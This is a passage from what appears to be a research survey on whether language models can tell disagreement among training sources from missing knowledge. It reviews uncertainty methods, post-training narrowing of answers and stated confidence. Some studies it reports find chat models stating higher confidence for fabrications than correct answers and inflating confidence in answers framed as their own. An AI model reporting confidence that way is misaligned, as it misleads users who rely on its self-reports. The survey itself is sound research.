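The last two rows show why corpus disagreement doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training longer on the same text would not reduce the uncertainty about Venning's birthplace, so that uncertainty is irreducible relative to the text. But she was born in only one place, and a parish register might show where.

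Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object that the two terms have no agreed meaning. In their example, a learner has ruled out all but two theories about a yes-or-no question: the answer is certainly yes, or it is certainly no. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining theories, which makes it maximal here. Others define it by how many theories remain, which makes it almost zero. Still others define it by how close the question is to the training data, which the example doesn't specify. Someone who has read all the documents on Venning and trusts both sides equally is in much the same position as this learner.

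Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two supposedly separate kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They conclude that the terms do not suit chatbots, which can often reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by asking the user a question. Their criticism applies mainly to the labels, and the two botanists still differ whatever we call the difference. For the rest of this section, p\* is the distribution of answers in the text, unless stated otherwise, and the problem is telling whether a model's spread matches it.

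### How often the model has seen the fact

A model is more likely to have learned a fact that many documents state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, learned facts during training. They asked it about 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each fact and the correct answer. The logarithm of this count correlated weakly with the probability of a correct answer after 41 billion tokens of training, but the correlation had reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

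The count predicts recall less well for individual facts. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, and predicting success above it and failure below it was right for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of English facts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the best cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were often common.

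Model size matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against scholarly databases. They fitted the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For 16 models from four families, the formula explained 60% of the variation. Within single families it explained 74 to 94%. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in published work raised it by about 0.08 across families. The number of published works is only a stand-in for the number of training documents.

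These results suggest a rough test for the two botanists, which is to count the documents about each. A large model has probably learned something from a hundred documents about Venning, so its even split likely comes from them. It may have learned nothing from three documents about Marrable. The test requires access to the corpus, and it is inconclusive when a fact is both obscure and disputed, such as a birthplace that five documents place in one town and five in another. Liu and colleagues counted only documents that mention the correct answer, so their counts would not show whether other documents give a different one.

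### Why the probabilities alone are not enough

Many methods treat a wide spread of answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. Tomov and colleagues prove that this works when each question has one right answer. In that case H(p\*) is zero, and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives the right answer. If there are two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.611 nats, the model gives neither answer more than 70% probability. The epistemic uncertainty is then at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, whichever answer is right.

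A model with a narrow spread can still be wrong, but not very often if its average loss is low. Suppose its average loss is 0.2 nats, and on four fifths of questions its entropy is no higher than that of a 95/5 split. By their theorem, it must give the right answer at least 95% of the probability on at least 91% of those questions.

Both guarantees disappear when the text supports several answers, and no calculation on the same probabilities can restore them. The proof compares two possible versions of p\* for any model distribution p over K answers. If p\* equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If p\* puts all its probability on the answer that p ranks lowest, the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. Since p is the same in both cases, every score computed from p is the same too. Venning and Marrable are an example with K = 2. Telling such cases apart requires evidence beyond p,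 such as the corpus, another model, the network's activations, or the model's response to a different prompt.

### Comparing a small model with a larger one

If a model is uncertain because it has learned too little, a larger model trained on the same text should be more certain. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They gave the same passages to a small and a large model and looked for tokens the small model was uncertain about. If the large model was nearly certain of the token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled it "aleatoric-like".

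They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. The passages came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training ended, so the large model could not have memorised them. The main test used only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, so that entropy was almost no help in predicting the label. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.94, against 0.54 for an entropy threshold. The same probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

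These scores are for an easier version of the task, which includes only tokens where the large model's entropy was either near zero or in the same range as the small model's. With every token included, the probe for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair was right about 75% of the time, down from the high 80s.

The comparison could work for the botanists. A larger model might learn Marrable's birthplace from three documents, while a model that matches frequencies would still answer 50/50 for Venning at any size. But if the large model hasn't learned Marrable's birthplace either, the method would mislabel his case as aleatoric. It would also mislabel Venning's case if the large model splits 98/2 in favor of one town. The entropy of that split is only 0.14 bits, which counts as nearly certain, so the method would treat a real disagreement as missing knowledge.

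The probe may have learned only to tell points where a sentence could continue in different ways, such as after "Vänern is", from points where only one name or date fits, such as after "Vänern is the largest lake in". That would be enough to predict many of the labels, but it would not distinguish the two botanists' cases, because the next word in both is the name of a town. An even split between two towns also has an entropy of 1 bit, which is below the range of the main test. Ahdritz and colleagues did not test the probe on facts on which sources disagree.

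### Putting an answer in the prompt

Another group of methods suggests an answer to the model and measures whether its probabilities move. The idea is that a model that has learned that several answers are possible will ignore the suggestion, while a model that has learned nothing will copy it. Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). In the version that Tomov and colleagues tested, the procedure is as follows:

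1. Sample an answer to the question.
2. Put it in a new prompt, after the words "A possible answer to the question", and ask the question again.
3. Record how probable each sampled answer is after each suggestion.
4. Compute the mutual information between the suggested answer and the next one, which is zero if the suggestions change nothing.

If the model still answers 50/50 for Venning after either suggestion, the mutual information is 0. If, for Marrable, it gives a probability of 90% to whichever town the prompt suggested, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.37 nats. A threshold between the two values would separate the cases.

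However, a model that represents disagreement perfectly may also follow the suggestion, because the suggestion can be evidence about what kind of source the text comes from. Suppose half the documents on Venning come from a kind of source that names A 90% of the time, and half from a kind that names A 10% of the time. If a text has already named A, it probably comes from the first kind, and the probability that its next statement also names A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The mutual information is then 0.22 nats, even though the model has the split right. The effect should be stronger within a single document, since an article that gives one birthplace seldom gives a different one a few lines later. The method is better suited to questions with several compatible answers, such as the singers of ABBA, because a page that names one may well go on to name another.

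Ahdritz and colleagues avoid part of this problem in a similar method, the *In-Context Learning Test*. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, they build a new prompt from the original prompt, the candidate token and the original prompt again. A special token marks each copy of the original prompt as the start of a new document. A new document about Venning could come from either kind of source, so an earlier document that names A should not affect the prediction. The researchers then take the lowest entropy across the new prompts. If it is low, at least one candidate token has made the model much more certain, which they treat as a sign of missing knowledge.

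They first tried the idea on a small transformer with about 100 million parameters, trained on artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. For some questions, they chose an answer at random and kept it fixed. For the others, they drew a new random answer every time the question appeared, so the training text contained both answers about equally often. In the examples they show, the trained model began close to 50/50 on both kinds of question. When the prompt included an answer to a fixed-answer question, the model copied it, whether it was right or wrong, but including an answer did not change the model's probabilities on the other questions.

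Of the experiments on these tests, this one is closest to the case of the two botanists, and the test separates the two kinds of question cleanly. But the first digit of every question showed which kind it was, so the model only had to learn what that digit meant. Documents on Venning have no such label. A model could still learn that some topics attract disagreement, but it would have to recognise those topics from their content.

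On real text, the results were weaker. The method had an AUC of 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using labels from the 30-billion one, compared with 0.56 for ordinary entropy. For the 30-billion model, with labels from the 65-billion one, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.55. In a separate comparison, removing the document markers cut the method's AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. On Pythia models, the method did no better than entropy. These tests used the same labels as the probe, so they do not show how the method handles contradictory sources.

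### Asking what the question means

Clarification methods rewrite the question instead of suggesting an answer. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe the usual procedure. A language model first writes several more specific versions of a question. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", each version might name a different sport. The model under test then answers every version. If C is the clarification and Y the answer, the aleatoric part is the mutual information

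MI(Y; C) = H(Y) − average of H(Y given C).

This is the amount of spread that disappears once the question is clear. Whatever spread remains counts as epistemic.

The formula gives the same result for Venning and Marrable. "Where was Orla Venning born?" is already clear, so rewording it leaves the answer at 50/50. The aleatoric part is therefore zero, and the formula counts the whole 0.693 nats as missing knowledge. A model might produce clarifications such as "according to encyclopedias" and "according to forum posts", which would turn a disagreement between sources into an ambiguity that the method could detect. But the model would need information about which sources give which answer, and it is usually instructed to produce only different meanings. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude questions with one meaning and several valid answers from the scope of their method.

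They also argue that the answers are unreliable even for detecting ambiguity. A model that has learned about only one sport may name the same champion for every sport, which hides the ambiguity. A model that is sensitive to wording may answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. Their own method ignores the answers and measures the variety of distinct interpretations. Averaged over three benchmarks, it detected ambiguous questions with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that use answers. A good clarification method could still help by removing ambiguous questions, such as the one about "CI", before researchers look for disagreement, but a method with an AUC of 0.63 would leave many of them in.

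### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues tested several methods on questions for which they had estimated p\* from text. They took the questions from *MAQA* (2024), where each question has several right answers at once, and AmbigQA, where many can be read in more than one way. They reworded each question to ask for a single answer, as in "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?". They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that mention both a keyword from the question and an accepted answer, and used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact.

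For the *Frozen* question, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, so p\* is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The finished sets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, with average entropies of 1.11 and 0.64 nats. Counts from two larger corpora, RedPajama and the Pile, mostly gave similar distributions, although the researchers did not check individual passages in those corpora.

They compared each method's score with the actual epistemic uncertainty, KL(p\* ‖ p). The table shows how often, in a pair of questions, the one with the higher score also had the higher epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Ranges cover the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one accepted answer per question.

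| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Suggested answers (Yadkori) | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Every method did worse on the questions with several answers, and most performed close to chance on MAQA. Yadkori and colleagues designed their method for such questions, yet it did little better than semantic entropy. When p\* was very spread out, several scores tended to be higher when epistemic uncertainty was lower, because a wide spread was then the correct output. For Venning, a model that answered A with 99% probability would have high epistemic uncertainty (1.61 nats) despite its narrow spread.

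Semantic entropy also scored lower with a larger model, falling on MAQA from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the 27-billion version. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't have the answer, so the spread in their answers mostly reflects ignorance. As models improve, more of that spread comes from answers the text supports, and entropy becomes a worse guide to what the models have not learned.

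None of this tests corpus disagreement. Elsa and Anna are both princesses in *Frozen*, so passages that name one don't contradict passages that name the other. The researchers counted only answers that the original datasets accept as correct, so a false version of a fact never enters p\*. The proof still applies to Venning, because it covers any p\* that spreads over several answers. It is unknown whether the methods would score as badly on contradictory sources.

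### How closely the models follow the counts

The same data could show whether models match the frequency of each answer, but Tomov and colleagues do not compare the model's split with p\* for each question. They note that nobody has shown that language models approach these distributions, even with unlimited data. Their main evidence is that larger Gemma models have a lower average KL(p\* ‖ p), which they interpret as a more accurate match to the distributions.

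A lower average divergence can also come from giving less probability to wrong answers. Suppose one model gives Elsa 95% and Anna 5%. Its divergence from the 67/33 split is 0.39 nats. Another model gives them 40% and 20% and spreads the remaining 40% over characters who aren't princesses. Its ratio between the two right answers is almost exactly correct, but its divergence is higher, at 0.51 nats. The average could therefore improve if larger models made fewer mistakes, even if they also favored the majority answer more strongly.

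The way Tomov and colleagues estimated p may exaggerate how much it favors likely answers. They drew 30 answers per question with each model's default sampling settings, which can exclude unlikely answers. Their formula, as printed, also weights each sampled answer by its probability, even though likely answers already appear more often in the sample. If the code doesn't remove repeated answers first, a model that matches the 67/33 split exactly would appear to give about 80/20. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the uncertainty scores fail than evidence for or against frequency matching. They report that the instruction-tuned versions depart much further from frequency matching, with an entropy near zero on most questions.

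### A small test on conflicting evidence

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tests similar scores on questions where sources do conflict. Alongside AmbigQA and TriviaQA, the researchers used NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources. One is whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, and there is evidence for both answers. They measured how well each score from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B picked out the questions labelled as ambiguous.

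On NCQA, the AUC was 0.50 for semantic entropy, 0.54 for the method of Yadkori and colleagues, 0.59 for the number of distinct answers among the model's samples, and 0.60 for a probe on a middle layer. This part of the set has only 100 questions, so even 0.60 is within about two standard errors of chance if the labels are roughly balanced. The same kind of probe reached 0.73 on AmbigQA. Either the model's activations carry more information about ambiguous wording than about conflicting evidence, or the conflicting-evidence set is too small to show what they carry about it.

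Even a high score on NCQA would not show that a model can tell disagreement from ignorance, because the task was to separate disputed questions from undisputed ones, and a model may be ignorant about either. NCQA also doesn't include counts of how often each answer appears in the training text. A more direct experiment would repeat the artificial task of Ahdritz and colleagues without the digit that marks each kind of question, and vary how often each question appears. The model would then see contradictory answers to some questions many times, and a fixed answer to others too rarely to learn it.

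## How post-training changes the spread, and what models say about their confidence

Frequency matching is a prediction about base models, but most people use post-trained ones. Tomov and colleagues found that post-trained models often give much less varied answers.

Post-training usually combines several methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue next-token training on example requests paired with good responses. In *preference training*, they make the model more likely to produce whichever of two responses a person or an automatic judge ranked higher. In *reward training*, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is reward training with a scoring model that predicts human preferences.

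### Why training on scores narrows the answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, on different text. An example response normally gives one definite answer. If every example about the fictional botanist Orla Venning named town A as her birthplace, the loss would be lowest when the model gave town A all the probability. Few disputed facts are likely to appear in the examples, so the wider effect is probably that the model learns a format of giving one answer per question.

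Reward training replaces the log loss. Suppose the scorer gives r_A points for naming town A and r_B for naming town B. A model that names A with probability q earns on average

q r_A + (1 − q) r_B.

This is linear in q, so its maximum is at one end. If r_A exceeds r_B by any amount, the best strategy is to name A every time, as it is when answers are scored for accuracy.

Training seldom reaches that maximum. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a small reward update by multiplying the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its score and η is the step size, and then renormalising. Each update raises the log odds of town A against town B by η(r_A − r_B). If each update adds 1, a 70/30 split becomes 86/14, then 95/5, then 98/2. If both towns earn the same score, the split stays at 70/30. The update only moves probability among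 responses the model could already give, and town B's probability never reaches zero.

How far the spread narrows therefore depends on whether the scorer treats the two answers differently. An answer key with one entry always treats them differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they get right, took its answers from Wikidata. Its key placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. An audit led to the removal of the question.

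Scoring rules also discourage admissions of doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an observation by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If the majority answer is marked correct on 70% of questions like Venning's, a model that always gives it scores 0.7 on average, while one that always abstains scores zero. Reward models, which score responses by imitating human preferences, can also encourage confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier research in which reward models often favoured confident responses, whether or not they were correct.

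### The same model before and after

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect widely known. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF harm their calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the same report for the explanation that RLHF can "collapse" the output distribution. The pattern also appears in openly released models from 2024 and 2025.

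Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six such models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. To measure *expected calibration error*, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. They ran the post-trained models twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once in the usual chat format.

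| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Error, base | Error, post-trained, plain prompt | Error, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

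Accuracy and calibration error both rose in every model. Post-training itself added 0.13 to the error on average, and the chat format another 0.03. Gemma 3 4B's error of 0.42, at 58% accuracy, is what one would expect if the model gave its chosen option nearly 100% every time. (This reading assumes that the score covers only the chosen option. The paper describes a score over all four, for which the same behaviour would give about 0.21.)

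These figures measure calibration on questions with one accepted answer. They show that post-training can make a model put far more probability on one answer than its accuracy justifies. The same effect would push a 70/30 split between two answers toward 100/0, but the experiment cannot confirm this because MMLU does not identify questions on which sources in the training text disagree.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the comparison to answers grouped by meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they lost this advantage and were systematically underconfident.

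Some of the lost spread may reappear as differences between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. *Mapping from Meaning* separates this variation from the variation in answers to a single wording. Rewording consistently accounted for a larger share of the total in Llama 2's chat version than in its base version. Suppose a chat model names A with 99% probability under seven wordings of the Venning question and B with 99% under three others. Its average over the ten is about 70/30, but an experimenter who tried only one wording would report majority collapse.

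Questions about values show a similar contrast. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared answer probabilities across related questions on one topic. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent than the chat version. Chat models were also less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights, while base models were about equally consistent across topics. Base models may be more consistent partly because their probabilities are flatter, since a model that stays near 50/50 on every question can't change its answer much.

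### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* is the broadest survey of how concentrated finished models' answers are. It gave most models each of its 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. The most common answer made up 58% of replies from all models in the median category, and at least 80% in 28 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies for trees. For 20 categories, the census compares the models' answers with American students' first responses in earlier psychological studies. The most common answer averaged 69% of responses among models and 36% among students, although the procedures differed.

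The winning answer was seldom the most frequent word in general text. Within a category, though, more frequent words tended to be chosen more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

The census also followed three openly released models through post-training, using 20 answers per prompt at each stage. The entropies below are in bits.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reward training |
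|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

For the largest model, this is a drop from the equivalent of about nine equally likely answers to about two, and most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning partly teaches the model to answer at all, because a base model may continue the prompt with something else. Comparing the probabilities of about six popular answers per category avoids this problem, and it shows that the order was largely in place before post-training. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model did not raise that percentage, but it increased the top answer's share of the probability among these candidates from 44 to 58%.

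In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) varied the fine-tuning examples for a Llama 3.1 base model. They taught it the format of a metaphor with 30 examples on other subjects, and it already had a favourite image for most of the topics they tested, such as a river for time. When they added one example with a topic's favourite image, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of the model's metaphors. When they instead added one with the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and an implausible image for time took hold only after five to seven copies of the example.

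If facts behave in the same way, fine-tuning would strengthen whichever birthplace the base model already favoured. Fortier and colleagues did not test facts.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that different models' answers continued to grow more alike in meaning during preference training. But further training does not always narrow the spread. In *The One-Word Census*, two DeepSeek releases shared an original base model, yet the earlier one gave eight identical answers in each of 35 categories and the later one did so in only 7.

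All this is weak evidence about disputed facts. Documents about oaks do not contradict documents about elms, so a model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree is never wrong. But a model that always names town A as Venning's birthplace leaves out a claim that appears in some documents and might be true.

### Stated confidence

*Verbalized confidence* is the certainty a model states in words or numbers. It is ordinary generated text, so it need not match the model's output probabilities. Researchers may ask for it along with the answer or in a second prompt, either as a percentage or on a scale such as "very low" to "very high". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a language model to rate how confident a hedged sentence sounds, from 0 to 100.

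Researchers compare these statements of confidence with whether the answers are right, using calibration error, AUC and the *Brier score*. AUC here compares the confidence of right and wrong answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A stated confidence of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

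Studies differ widely on how well models' reported confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, with results ranging from nearly perfect to worse than chance. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models on 100 TriviaQA questions, although these figures rest on only nine and eight wrong answers. Rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36 in four model families, which means that confidence was usually higher for fabrications than for correct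 answers.

Models' stated confidences in competing answers also don't behave like probabilities, which would add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of four options in turn. In chat format, Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.71. Only one option in four is correct, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 96% across four mutually exclusive options. Averaged over the six models, stated percentages were 18 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

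Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated how training documents influence these statements of confidence. For each question, they compared ten documents that resembled the question and answer with ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the documents about the question had the greater influence 1.42 times as often as the others. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 0.78, so generic wording about confidence more often had the greater influence. The method is rough, and the larger model's average influence scores suggested the opposite. If generic wording does determine the stated confidence, disagreement among documents about Venning is unlikely to affect it.

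Developers can train stated confidence directly. Guo and colleagues had a model state its confidence p in each answer, then gave it 2p − p² points if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the answer is right with probability c, the expected reward is 2cp − p², which is highest only when p = c, so the rule is strictly proper, like log loss. Training with it cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged, so reward training doesn't have to produce overconfidence.

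But the rule only teaches a model how often its answers match the answer key. If the key gives the majority answer on 95% of questions whose sources split 70/30, a model giving that answer does best by stating 95% confidence, which no longer reflects how divided the sources are.

### "I am 70% sure" and "70% of sources say A"

A model could make three different statements about Venning's birthplace. "I am 70% sure that it was A" is about how likely the answer is to be right, "Sources disagree" is about whether incompatible versions exist, and "About 70% of sources say A" is about what share of sources give A. All three documents on the birthplace of Ivo Marrable, the other fictional person, name A, but the model never learned it, so it could be unsure of the answer even though the sources agree.

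| Situation | Appropriate confidence in A | Do sources disagree? | Share of sources for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venning, when such majorities are right 70% of the time | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| Venning, when a reliable birth record also confirms A | about 99% | Yes | 70% |
| Marrable, whose birthplace the model has not learned | 50% | No | 100% |

A stated confidence of 70% does not mean that sources disagree. Tests of verbalized confidence don't include a count of the training documents that support each answer, so they can't show whether the stated confidence matches the share of documents that do.

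In the exploratory study *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), van de Sande, Acar and colleagues selected climate claims that fact-checkers and three models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, had all judged false. They reworded each claim in six ways to express uncertainty, for example with "may" or "It is believed that". The models no longer called about a quarter of the reworded claims false.

The researchers separately asked each model to estimate, from 1 to 100, how often people make a statement of that type. With each ten-point increase in the estimate, the odds of a verdict other than "false" rose by a factor of about 2.0 in the OpenAI model, 1.6 in DeepSeek's and 1.3 in Meta's.

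The result is compatible with models treating common claims as more credible, but the evidence is weak. The estimates explained little of the variation in verdicts, especially in the Meta and DeepSeek models, and nobody compared the estimates with actual counts. The wording may also have caused the link. Phrases such as "It is believed that" changed about half the verdicts, and a sentence about what people believe can be true even if the belief is false. If models also rate such sentences as common, their frequency estimates and verdicts would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

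No published study appears to have counted how often each version of a fact occurs in the training text and then asked models how confident they are about that fact. The closest tests put the conflicting evidence in the prompt. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) found that models assigned a lower probability to their verdict on a claim when PubMed, Google and Wikipedia results disagreed about it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower confidence, though inconsistently. Disagreement in the prompt can therefore lower a model's confidence, but disagreement spread across its training text may not have the same effect.

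### Volunteering that a question is contested

Chat models often mention a controversy without being asked. In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, to 12 chat models, mostly from 2024. The prompt contained no hint that the questions were debatable. According to one automatic judge, the share of answers that acknowledged a debate ranged from 72% (Phi-3 mini) to 95% (GPT-4o). When the prompt pointed out the debate and asked for detail, five of the models reached 96% or more on a smaller sample.

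This is much more openness than the narrow output probabilities suggest. However, the main test contained only debatable questions, so a model that called everything debatable would score 100%. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could exploit the measure to make models present settled facts as open debates. The judges were also imperfect, agreeing with human labels at most about 80% of the time.

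A model can learn to hedge on famous controversies without representing how its sources are divided. Post-training examples may teach it to answer questions about religion or politics with "views differ", so that the topic alone triggers the phrase. *DELPHI* (2023), an earlier test, counted even the stock phrase "As an AI language model" as acknowledging controversy, although it carries no information about the subject.

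Hedging also depends on the task. *MillStone* (2025) measured which side nine models took on controversial policy issues. On each of 21 issues, including some on which people are divided, nearly all of the models' responses supported the same side.

Obscure facts would provide a better test. Researchers could train a model on contradictory documents about some invented people, like Venning, and unanimous documents about others, without any text that points out the contradictions. Post-training would have to be the same for both groups. If the model then mentioned a conflict unprompted for the first group only, and more often as the split approached 50/50, a habit tied to famous topics could not explain the result.

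### When a definite answer is appropriate

A definite answer is often the right one. Sources can disagree because some copied a mistake, and a model that gives equal space to both versions would mislead its users. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that mainstream science dominates online text in technical fields, so models usually reproduce the mainstream answer even without expert judgment. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), an answer to a historical question passes only if it reflects the account that scholars accept and avoids supporting the revisionist one. By contrast, an illustration in Xu and colleagues' paper lists extraterrestrial visitors among the perspectives on how crop circles form. A model can earn credit there for treating a question as open when the evidence answers it well.

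A definite answer is hardest to justify where there is no such evidence, or where the user needs to know that a dispute exists. Six countries dispute the Spratly Islands. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o assigned them to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and to China when asked in Chinese. Each answer looked settled on its own, and a reader could see the conflict only by comparing answers across languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of a question also changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine.

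An answer can take a side and still report the split. For example, it can name A as Venning's likely birthplace, give the reason, and add that a substantial minority of sources name B. A scorer that checks only for "A" gives this answer the same credit as "A" alone, so training on that score does not reward mentioning the minority version.

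## Signs of competing answers inside the network

A chat model that always names town A as the birthplace of Orla Venning, the fictional botanist, may still represent both towns in the calculations that lead to its answer. Several research groups have looked for such competing answers by recording or altering the numbers a network computes as it produces a response.

### Reading and changing activations

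A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Each layer has an *attention* part, which copies information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP* part, which processes each token's vector separately. The attention part has several *heads* that work in parallel. After the last layer, a matrix W converts the final token's vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

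The *logit lens* applies this last step early. If x is the final token's vector after layer l, the lens computes

P_l = softmax(W x),

which is roughly what the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that the earlier layers already use the format that W is meant to read, and this assumption becomes less reliable the earlier the layer.

*Activation patching* tests what a component does by changing its activations. Suppose a model answers B when asked about Venning. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about another botanist, whom every document places in town A, and saves the activations. The experimenter then repeats the Venning run, replaces one component's activations with the saved ones, and lets the later layers recompute. If the answer changes from B to A, that component can influence which town the model names.

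A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example the probability that a statement is true. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the network uses it.

### One thousand people with two biographies

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used the logit lens and patching to study facts that a model had learned in two versions. They generated short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and, for 1,000 of them, added a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for instance, studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The university names are random strings that begin with different tokens, so the researchers could follow the competition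 between "Uk" and "Oh".

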